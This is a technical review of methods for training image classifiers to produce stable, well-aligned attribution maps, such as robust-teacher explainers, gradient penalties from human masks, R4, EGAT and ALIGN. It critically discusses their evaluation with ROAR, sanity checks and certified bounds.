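Noack and colleagues used the maps of an adversarially trained network as targets to make predictions robust. *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment* (Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues, 2021) uses such maps to train a network to produce explanations. It adds a branch, called the explainer, to an ordinary classifier and trains the branch to reproduce the maps of an adversarially trained version of the classifier. The network then returns a class and a map together, without computing a gradient for the explanation.

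### Three stages of training

1. Train the teacher. This is a second network with the same architecture as the classifier, trained on images that PGD has altered. Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of total length 1.5 and took 20 steps, settings they chose by a grid search. The teacher's only job is to supply maps.
2. Compute the targets. For each training image $x$, the target $t(x)$ is the teacher's SmoothGrad map.
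3. Train the classifier and the explainer together on unaltered images, with the loss

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\|E(h(x)) - t(x)\|_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $h(x)$ is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, $E$ is the explainer, and $\lambda = 0.35$.

The explainer has four deconvolutional layers, which enlarge a grid where ordinary convolutional layers usually shrink it. They have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals in a steady range. Grad-CAM merges the channels of the same layer into one map and enlarges it by interpolation, whereas the explainer receives every channel and learns how to enlarge them. (Zeng and colleagues give a stride of 3, which would normally make the grid 81 times as wide after four layers. They may have meant the filter size.)

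The classifier is a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 or on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls in steps, and batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 128 for TinyImageNet. In the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer has only 4 × 4 positions, each corresponding to a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The explainer has to reconstruct any finer detail from the 512 channels.

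### The case for making the map an output

Zeng and colleagues draw the map from the network's own features for two reasons. Methods that explain an already trained network can produce maps that hardly depend on it, and methods that pass scores backward have problems such as saturation, where the gradient is zero even though the feature matters. Their design should tie the explanation to the model and avoid the backward pass.

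The design avoids the backward pass at inference, but its training targets are still gradients. If the teacher's gradient has saturated for a feature, the explainer learns to leave that feature out.

The map is also less closely tied to the model than it may seem. In some models the explanation determines the prediction, but here the classifier doesn't use the map, and the explainer may rely on channels that the classifier ignores. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, and the classifier gives the second a weight of zero for every class. The explainer can still compute its whole map from the second channel. Training even encourages this, because information stored there lowers the alignment loss without affecting the classification loss.

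### Removing pixels and retraining

The main evidence for the method comes from remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test that Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Older tests blanked out the pixels that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. But a network may fail on such images because its training included nothing like them. When Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the fall was not caused by lost information.

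ROAR therefore trains a new network for every test:

- rank the pixels of every training and test image by the attribution map;
- replace the top share, say 80%, with the average colour;
- train a new network from random weights on the altered training images;
- measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the map identified pixels the new network needed. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. In their tests, plain gradients, IG, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them did far better.

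The table shows the accuracy Zeng and colleagues report after removing each share of pixels and retraining. Occlusion measures how much the output changes as a small patch covers each part of the image in turn.

| Source of the map | CIFAR-10, 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | TinyImageNet, 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.00% | 89.27% | 87.68% | 82.17% | 49.66% | 38.25% |
| Saliency | 91.08% | 88.86% | 86.34% | 80.04% | 48.35% | 36.81% |
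| SmoothGrad | 90.20% | 86.37% | 80.18% | 69.91% | 49.88% | 32.65% |
| Occlusion | 85.96% | 79.31% | 71.04% | 57.71% | 46.85% | 24.05% |
| The robust teacher | 88.40% | 81.45% | 74.50% | 63.74% | 43.22% | 26.51% |
| Explainer, ordinary teacher | 91.18% | 88.24% | 86.68% | 81.47% | 48.64% | 37.88% |
| Explainer, robust teacher | 86.63% | 77.34% | 67.46% | 54.92% | 43.32% | 19.80% |

The explainer does best on both datasets when 40% or more of the pixels are removed. At 20%, occlusion beats it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the teacher's maps beat it by 0.1 points on TinyImageNet. Zeng and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference.

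The results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. With targets from an ordinarily trained network, the explainer scores 81.47% at 80% removal, hardly better than random. The branch's ability to find the important pixels therefore seems to come from the robust teacher.

### Why the explainer outscores its teacher

A perfect copy of the teacher's maps would score 63.74% at 80% removal on CIFAR-10. The explainer scores 54.92%, where lower is better, so its advantage must come from differences between its maps and the teacher's.

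The most likely difference is smoothness. An explainer that works from a coarse grid tends to produce broad patches, and ROAR gives broad patches better scores whether or not they reflect how the model works. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs at random, without using a network to choose the pixels. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, but 28% accurate when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. A network can easily guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't easily guess the bird's head when a rectangle covers it.

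Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Among the unblurred maps on CIFAR-10, the roughness of the mask alone accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in retrained accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for its own method, which matched the best ones on CIFAR-10 once its maps were smoothed. Occlusion, the explainer's closest rival, also works in patches, which were 4 × 4 pixels here.

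The mask can also reveal an image's class, because the removed pixels can form the shape of the object. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It still classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that received the full images. ROAR therefore penalises maps that trace an object's outline sharply, which may count against the teacher's maps more than against the explainer's blurrier ones. Rong and colleagues propose replacing the removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect, but Song and colleagues found that the bias toward blurry maps remained.

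The explainer trained on the ordinary teacher has the same architecture and still scores badly, so smoothness can't fully explain why the one trained on the robust teacher does better. But this result doesn't settle how much smoothness contributes. If the target maps are mostly unpredictable noise, an explainer trained with a squared-distance kind of loss can do little better than draw something close to an average, and the ranking of pixels in a nearly flat map is almost arbitrary. Blurring the robust teacher's maps and running ROAR on them directly would be a better test. If they also scored about 55%, the explainer's only advantage would be speed.

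Zeng and colleagues describe their method as a variant of class activation mapping, but they also don't compare it with Grad-CAM or any other method of that type. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, Grad-CAM was one of the best methods under ROAR. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures on ImageNet. Adversarial training made gradient-based maps better at locating objects but made no significant difference to class activation maps, so a developer who wants a coarse map of where the object is can perhaps get one from the ordinary classifier, without a teacher.

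### Information in the pixels, or use by the model

Zeng and colleagues conclude from the scores of the robust maps that an adversarially trained network explains its ordinary counterpart more faithfully than the counterpart's own gradients do. This is surprising because the two networks compute different functions. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier used only $x_1$, the one feature that the ordinary classifier ignored, so the robust classifier's map would mislead a user about which features the ordinary one relied on.

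ROAR can't detect this kind of error because it never tests the network that the map is supposed to explain. Suppose the feature $x_1$ always matches the label, $x_2$ matches it 80% of the time, and a network has learned to use only $x_2$.

| Map | Feature removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Credits $x_2$ (true) | $x_2$ | 100%, using $x_1$ |
| Credits $x_1$ (false) | $x_1$ | 80%, using $x_2$ |

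The false map gets the better score because $x_1$ carries more information about the label. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the map, but argue that if accuracy falls, the original model very likely used the removed pixels too. This inference is reasonable when there is only one way to recognise a class. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more cautiously, as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

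The best support for Zeng and colleagues' claim comes from a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other holds a fixed, uninformative pattern. The order of the blocks is random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues trace the error to leakage between images, where the gradient highlights the top block in one image because other images have their digit there.

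An accurate network can hardly be getting the class from the fixed pattern, so here the robust network's map is arguably a better account of what both networks use. This argument depends on the images containing only one source of information about the class. In photographs, an ordinary network may use texture or background where its robust counterpart uses shape. Developers most need to know what the ordinary network is doing in these cases, but an explainer trained on the robust network's maps would tend to hide the difference.

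### A sanity check that the explainer can hardly fail

Zeng and colleagues' other test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers. A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't be explaining what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomise the layers either cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, or one at a time with the rest intact. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

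Attribution maps need to be compared numerically because they can look similar even when their scores differ. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, the integrated gradients (IG) map of a bird still looked like the bird, because IG multiplies the gradient by the input image. But the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

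Zeng and colleagues randomised the convolutional layers in ResNet-18's last block and compared a few maps by eye. They report that saliency, DeepLIFT and IG failed this test, while their own method passed. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency does respond to random weights, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same for DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified. The failures may therefore be due more to judging by eye than to the methods.

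The explainer's success in the randomisation test is also weak evidence. The explainer takes its input directly from the block that Zeng and colleagues randomised, so its output was bound to change. A branch trained to convert the photograph to black and white would also have passed.

The standard version of the test starts by randomising the output layer, and the explainer would do badly at this step because it uses the features $h(x)$ from just before that layer. The predictions would become random guesses, but $h(x)$ and the explainer's maps would stay the same. Grad-CAM's map would change, because the gradient of the class score passes through the output layer. For the same reason, Grad-CAM can give separate maps for "cat" and "dog" in one picture, while the explainer gives only one map per image.

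Adebayo and colleagues' second check would be more revealing here. They train a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and see whether the maps change. If a developer shuffled the classifier's labels but kept the teacher's maps as targets, the alignment loss would still train the classifier to produce the same maps, even though it was now memorising shuffled labels.

### Speed and stability

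The explainer's clearest advantage is speed. On an ordinary processor, it took 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 19 for a saliency map, 972 for SmoothGrad, 1,385 for IG and 1,875 for occlusion. That makes it about 200 times as fast as occlusion, the method with the closest ROAR scores, but only twice as fast as a plain gradient. Training takes longer, because the developer has to train a second network adversarially and compute smoothed maps for the whole training set. The extra training may be worthwhile for a system that has to explain millions of predictions.

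Whether the explainer's maps are stable is an open question. Zeng and colleagues chose adversarially trained teachers partly because Singh and colleagues had found the maps of such networks to be robust, but their main text reports no attribution attack on the explainer. The explainer's maps could be fragile even if the teacher's are stable, because the loss compares the two maps only at unaltered training images and doesn't limit how the explainer's map changes around those images.

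The explainer may even be easier to attack than a saliency map. Its map is an ordinary network output, so an attacker needs no second derivatives and can use a single backward pass to find the direction that changes the map most, much as in an attack on the prediction. The classifier beneath it also trains only on unaltered images, so its features are probably about as easy to disturb as those of ordinary networks. Attacking $E(h(x))$ with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues would test the explainer's robustness with little computation.

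### Matching the classifier's own gradients

Many of these doubts arise because a separate branch produces the map. The alternative is to train the classifier itself so that its input gradient resembles the teacher's. The saliency map is then still the exact gradient of the classifier's output.

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) train a student model to reproduce the gradients of a robust teacher. Their loss adds two terms to the usual one. The first is the squared distance between the student's gradient and the teacher's. The second comes from a discriminator, a small extra network that learns to tell the two kinds of gradient apart while the student learns to make them indistinguishable. The aim is to make the student's predictions robust without training it on altered images. The teacher can have a different architecture and come from a different task.

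| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Attacked, 5 PGD steps | Attacked, 20 steps | Attacked, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher from TinyImageNet, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| The same teacher, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

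The first student is nearly as robust as an adversarially trained model, and each training epoch takes less than half as long (347 seconds against 815). The second student looks more robust than the adversarially trained model under a five-step attack but much less robust under a hundred-step attack, so testing with only the weak attack would have given the wrong ranking. Part of the students' robustness may come from smaller gradients, as it did in Noack and colleagues' experiment with shuffled maps.

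Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, use the same two terms and add a second phase of training. They keep only the highest-scored pixels of the teacher's map, starting with nearly all of the pixels and ending with half, and train the gradient of the student's loss to match those that remain. An attacker who follows that gradient should find little to exploit outside the object. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 90.63% accuracy and 54.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.25% and 44.04% for standard adversarial training.

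As with the explainer, the teacher's robustness matters. When Sarkar and colleagues used a teacher trained adversarially on TinyImageNet and then fine-tuned on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the student's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 46.60%. With a teacher trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself, it was 59.59%. On CIFAR-100, the more robust teacher also raised the student's accuracy under attack, from 24.06% to 28.32%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 74.6% to 69.8%.

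Both papers' methods are designed to protect predictions, and their main results measure accuracy under attack, not how much the attribution maps change. Gradients matched only at unaltered images can also still change direction between those images. To get stable explanations this way, a developer would still have to test the student models with an attribution attack, and perhaps also match the gradients at altered images.

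## Aligning attributions with human annotations

The target maps in the last two sections came from the input image or another network. A person can also supply the target, by marking which parts of each training image should or shouldn't matter. The usual aim is to stop a network from relying on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) mentions networks that used hospital tags on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia. A tag predicts the label if one hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases, but it doesn't help at a new hospital.

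### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such markings into a training loss. An annotator gives each image a mask $m$, with $m_i = 1$ for every feature that should be irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The loss for one image is

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\sum_i\Big(m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log P_k(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2$$

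The first term is the usual classification loss and the last is weight decay. The middle term penalises the gradient at the masked features, which pushes the network to classify the image without using them.

Suppose an X-ray has only two features, a shadow on the lung ($x_1$) and a hospital tag ($x_2$). In training, both are 1 for every pneumonia patient and −1 for everyone else. The network computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and diagnoses pneumonia if it is positive. The annotator masks the tag. The table shows the middle term without the factor $\lambda$. Its last column is for a pneumonia patient whose scan has no tag, so $(x_1, x_2) = (1, −1)$.

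| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Score, training patient | Penalty | Score, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | 14.9 | −4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three networks fit the training data equally well. Weight decay favours (2, 2), and only the penalty favours the network that works at the new hospital.

Ross and colleagues penalise the gradients of irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant features should be. Even relevant features should have small gradients far from the decision boundary. Because the penalty uses log-probabilities, the network cannot lower it by adding the same function to every logit.

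They tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, where each digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on normal MNIST. When the annotation masks marked the squares, training with the penalty restored the normal accuracy.

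Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a network that uses it scores better on them. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal.

### A zero penalty with the shortcut intact

The penalty applies only to the gradient at the training images, and a curved network can have a small gradient there while still using the shortcut. Let the tag's brightness $t$ be 0 on scans without a tag and 1 on scans with one, and let the network's score be

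$$8(3t^2 - 2t^3) - 4$$

The score is −4 without the tag and 4 with it, so the diagnosis depends entirely on the tag. But the slope, $48t(1-t)$, is zero in both cases, and so is the penalty. At $t = 0.1$ the slope is 4.3. Fragile attributions are therefore a poor training signal, because a reassuring map at one point is weak evidence about how the network behaves a short distance away.

Heo and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network with two inputs. After training with the penalty, its decision boundary ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between. They also proved a version of the result for Gaussian processes, a family of models with adjustable smoothness. Changing the shortcut changes the output even when the slope is zero at every training point, and the effect becomes small only if the whole function is very smooth.

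Strong weight decay can provide that smoothness, but it also weakens the network's response to useful features. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) varied weight decay and the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks. The accuracy of Ross's method depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on the number of masks. Some of the improvement credited to annotations may therefore come from smoothing.

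Heo and colleagues' remedy is to perturb the masked features during training and require the network to keep classifying the image correctly:

$$\ell(x,y) + \alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + m\odot\delta,\, y)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only masked features move. This has trouble when the mask is large, because PGD may not find the worst change among so many pixels. In their harder version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the picture. Accuracy on the worst-classified digit was 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with PGD on the masked pixels, and 95.8% with both.

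### Penalising the gradient throughout the neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues combine the two ideas in a single term. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

The gradient at the masked features must now stay small while those features change. In the tag example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the maximum is 4.3 instead of zero. Since the useful features stay fixed, $\epsilon$ can be much larger than in ordinary adversarial training.

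If the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta^*$ in this neighbourhood, Ghitu and colleagues conclude that changing the masked features moves the output by at most

$$\delta^*\epsilon\,(1 + \tfrac12\epsilon)$$

The proof wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian. The slope of $\sin(100t)/100$ never exceeds 1, for example, but its second derivative reaches 100. The conclusion still holds, because a function can't change by more than its largest slope times the distance, which gives an even tighter bound of $\delta^*\epsilon$. For example, if the slope for the tag never exceeds 0.1 over its whole range from 0 to 1, the tag can move the score by at most 0.1.

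Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so the paper uses three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst, Adv-R4 searches with PGD, and Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the maximum. The paper's formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at $x$, not how large it becomes. Taken literally, they would not penalise a linear network that used only the tag, so the written algorithms don't quite match the objective.

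The table shows accuracy on the group of test images that each network classifies worst. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to pictures of skin lesions. In ISIC, another set of skin lesion pictures, about half of the benign cases already have a coloured patch. In Plant, the shortcut is the background behind a leaf.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.39% | 48.39% | 51.66% | 52.53% |
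| Ross's penalty | 85.43% | 68.32% | 63.00% | 64.80% |
| Ross's penalty on SmoothGrad maps | 85.28% | 70.78% | 64.59% | 61.86% |
| Heo's method with Ross's penalty | 88.05% | 70.13% | 70.91% | 75.97% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.92% | 69.47% | 78.15% | 66.45% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51% | 70.47% | 66.65% | 79.20% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.70% | 78.11% | 71.52% | 82.25% |

Replacing the gradient with a SmoothGrad map hardly helps, so the network itself has to be made more stable, not just the explanation method. Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 cuts misclassifications by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. Measured by group-averaged accuracy, Cert-R4 makes 57% fewer errors than Heo's combined method on Decoy MNIST, 27% fewer on Decoy DERM and Plant, and 12% fewer on ISIC. The results on real photographs are noisy, though. Rand-R4's score on Plant has a standard deviation of 29 points across runs.

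Cert-R4 performs best most often but is the hardest to use. Its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the size of the network, and they report no Cert-R4 results for their two largest models, ResNet-18 and BERT. Adv-R4 works on both. In one test, Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. On the worst group of test reviews, BERT's accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with Ross's penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4.

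### Keeping the alignment under attack

R4 guards only against changes in the masked features, but an attacker can change any pixel. In *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian describe a trade-off between attribution maps that are stable under attack and ones that highlight the object.

EGAT, the 2026 method of Chen and colleagues, aims for both. Each update attacks the image $x$ with PGD to get an altered image $x'$, then computes the Grad-CAM maps $A(x)$ and $A(x')$. To the classification loss and its penalty on changes in the prediction and the map, EGAT adds

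$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(A(x), M(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$$

The guide $M(x)$ is high where the image is relevant, and the binary cross-entropy (BCE) is lower when the map matches the guide. The alignment term uses only the original image, but if $A(x)$ is close to the guide and $A(x')$ is close to $A(x)$, the map of the attacked image must also be fairly close to the guide. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$, blends two images of the same class and trains the network to classify the blend correctly and to give it a map that is the same blend of the two original maps. This term also keeps the maps sparse.

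By default, the guide is a black-and-white copy of the image rather than a human annotation. This avoids the need for annotation, but the guide, like ART's target, favours bright pixels whether or not they matter.

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on VLCS, which has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, and on Terra Incognita, which has about 11,000 pictures of animals from cameras at four locations. They compared EGAT with ordinary training and six other methods, including IG-NORM, a penalty on the input gradient, and SGDrop, which hides the most salient features during training. The table shows accuracy on VLCS under a ten-step PGD attack.

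| | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the other methods | 77.43% | 7.31% | 12.38% | 15.55% |
| EGAT without the guide | 97.34% | 55.66% | 55.23% | 47.59% |
| EGAT | 98.23% | 55.66% | 52.19% | 45.18% |

EGAT outperforms its competitors by a wide margin, but it does about as well without the guide. The gain comes from training on attacked images, and the comparison does not include standard adversarial training. The guide also did not reliably improve the explanations. If an explanation is good, removing the region it highlights should sharply lower the probability of the correct class. Adding the guide made this drop larger on four of the eight datasets and smaller on the other four.

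The best evidence for human annotation comes from a side experiment in which Chen and colleagues replaced the black-and-white guides with human annotations. The network was apparently trained on Caltech101 (the caption gives VOC2007, but the figures match the paper's other Caltech101 results). Its accuracy on other datasets rose from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09, and from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe.

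### Learning the masks

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network, the masker, to generate the masks. Their method, ALIGN, first trains the classifier alone for 200 iterations, then alternates between the two networks for another 100.

When the masker's turn comes, the classifier stays fixed. The masker outputs a soft mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1, and learns to lower

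$$\Big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big) - 1\Big)^2 + 10\,\|M\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The first term is small when the classifier recognises the image from the highlighted part and fails on the remainder. The others keep the mask small and free of abrupt edges. Then the masker stays fixed while the classifier trains on the classification loss, a cross-entropy that pulls its Grad-CAM map toward the mask, and a blending term like EGAT's.

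The masker learns what is relevant from the classifier, so it can reinforce the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.98 whenever the hospital tag is visible and 0.02 otherwise. The first term is $(0.98 - 0.02 - 1)^2 = 0.0016$ for a mask over the tag and $(0.02 - 0.98 - 1)^2 = 3.84$ for a mask over the lungs. The masker would therefore highlight the tag, and the alignment loss would then train the classifier to keep using it. ALIGN has no replacement for a human annotator's knowledge of what the training data don't contain.

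Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN with a ResNet-18 on the same two collections, against ordinary training and five other methods, again including SGDrop. When the training and test images came from the same source, ALIGN had the highest accuracy on six of the eight datasets, with leads ranging from 0.03 points on Caltech101 to 3.1 points at one camera location. Images from a new source are the harder test of whether a network has avoided shortcuts. On these, ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods tested in 8 of 12 pairings on VLCS but only 1 of 12 on Terra Incognita. The Terra Incognita result is discouraging because new camera locations bring new backgrounds, and masks should help with that kind of change.

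Their experiments also show that a poor mask can be worse than none. They tried fixed masks from SAM, a general-purpose model that divides a picture into objects but does not identify which one determines the label. Accuracy was lower than without masks on all four VLCS datasets, with the largest drop, 2.7 points, on LabelMe.

### What annotation costs, and when the annotator is wrong

Outlining irrelevant regions by hand takes a lot of work, as Heo and colleagues acknowledge, but developers can often avoid most of it. A program can find a shortcut that always looks the same, such as the coloured patches in ISIC. Rough boxes may do instead of outlines, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that even a few boxes give fine control over what a network uses. In a toy problem, Ross and colleagues annotated only 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset,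 and this changed the rule that the network learned, as long as every training batch included annotated examples. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for 20% of the images were enough.

Ross and colleagues also propose a method that needs no masks in advance. They train a network, mask the features with the largest gradients, train another network that has to avoid relying on them, and repeat. An expert then chooses among a few networks instead of marking thousands of images. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already did not rely on the grey squares.

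Errors in the masks matter more than the number of masks. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged the masks and found that shrinking them did little harm, while enlarging them did the most, because the penalty then suppressed useful features too. An annotator who is unsure where a shortcut ends should therefore draw the smaller mask. But if annotators miss a shortcut altogether, the network may rely on it more heavily once it can no longer use the ones they masked.

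Training with a correct mask can still lower accuracy on some classes. In Heo and colleagues' tests on ISIC, Ross's penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The ordinary network probably caught more cancers by wrongly treating the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Combining the penalty with PGD on the masked pixels gave 69.6% on the benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers. A clinic might still prefer the ordinary network if missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

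Sometimes the annotator is wrong about what predicts the label. Ross and colleagues recall a model that associated asthma with lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor who saw the model's explanation might mask asthma as a misleading feature. The model would then stop treating asthma as protective, but it couldn't learn that asthma is dangerous either, because the penalty removes a feature's influence in both directions.

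The approach also assumes that the shortcut is confined to part of the image. If two hospitals' scanners produce different contrast, the shortcut is present in every pixel of the lungs, and an expert who outlines the lungs perfectly will still include it. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach on medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the scan, and changed the correlation between training and testing. Ross's penalty and similar methods helped the networks cope with the change, but networks whose maps agreed better with the experts' masks did not reliably generalise better. In a synthetic dataset, a network trained on images that were scrambled outside the mask generalised well even though its maps still highlighted the shortcut.

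## Guaranteed limits on how far an explanation can move

Almost all the robustness scores above come from attacks that researchers ran, and a better attack might have changed the same maps more. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a map by more than a stated amount.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

The largest change an attack finds in an explanation is a lower bound on the maximum possible change, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack leaves 80% of the top features in place and a certificate guarantees that at least 30% will stay, then in the worst case between 30% and 80% of them stay.

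In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD fails to fool a small convolutional network, but an exhaustive search finds a perturbed image that the network misclassifies as a "two". Wicker, Heo and colleagues argue in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) that defences of explanations built around known attacks likewise can't guarantee protection against more sophisticated ones. Similar defences of predictions have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

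An image of 150,528 values has too many possible changes to check individually, so a guarantee has to come from a mathematical limit. One approach averages the attribution map over random noise added to the image, which limits how fast the averaged map can change for any network. Another tracks ranges of values through the network.

### From bounded scores to guaranteed ranks

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, take the first approach, building on SmoothGrad. Let every score lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar h_i(x)$ be the average score of feature $i$ over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker moves the image by a total (Euclidean) length of at most $\rho$, to $\tilde x$, then

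$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x)) - \tfrac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; \bar h_i(\tilde x) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x)) + \tfrac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, a score of 0.50 can fall to 0.44 or rise to 0.56, but no further.

Moving the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\rho$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The average changes most if the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move and 0 on the other. The formula gives the change in that case, so no network's average can change by more, however curved the network is.

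Feature $i$ is therefore sure to stay ahead of feature $j$ if the lowest score that $i$ can fall to is at least the highest that $j$ can reach:

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x)) - \tfrac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \;\ge\; \bar h_j(x)$$

Guarantees about pairs of features also give a lower bound on top-k intersection. At least $i$ of the original top $k$ features remain in the top $k$ if the $i$-th highest score is sure to stay ahead of the $(2k-i)$-th. For example, suppose $k = 10$ and the seventh-highest score is sure to stay ahead of the thirteenth. If only six of the original top ten remained, there would be four newcomers, and at least one of them would have started in fourteenth place or lower. But the original top seven all stay ahead of that newcomer, so all seven would also be in the new top ten, which contradicts the assumption that only six remained.

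This method gives practically no guarantee for rescaled SmoothGrad maps. When Levine and colleagues averaged squared gradients on ImageNet, the best certified overlap was 0.023%, probably because one very large gradient sets the scale for the whole map and leaves the other scores close together near zero.

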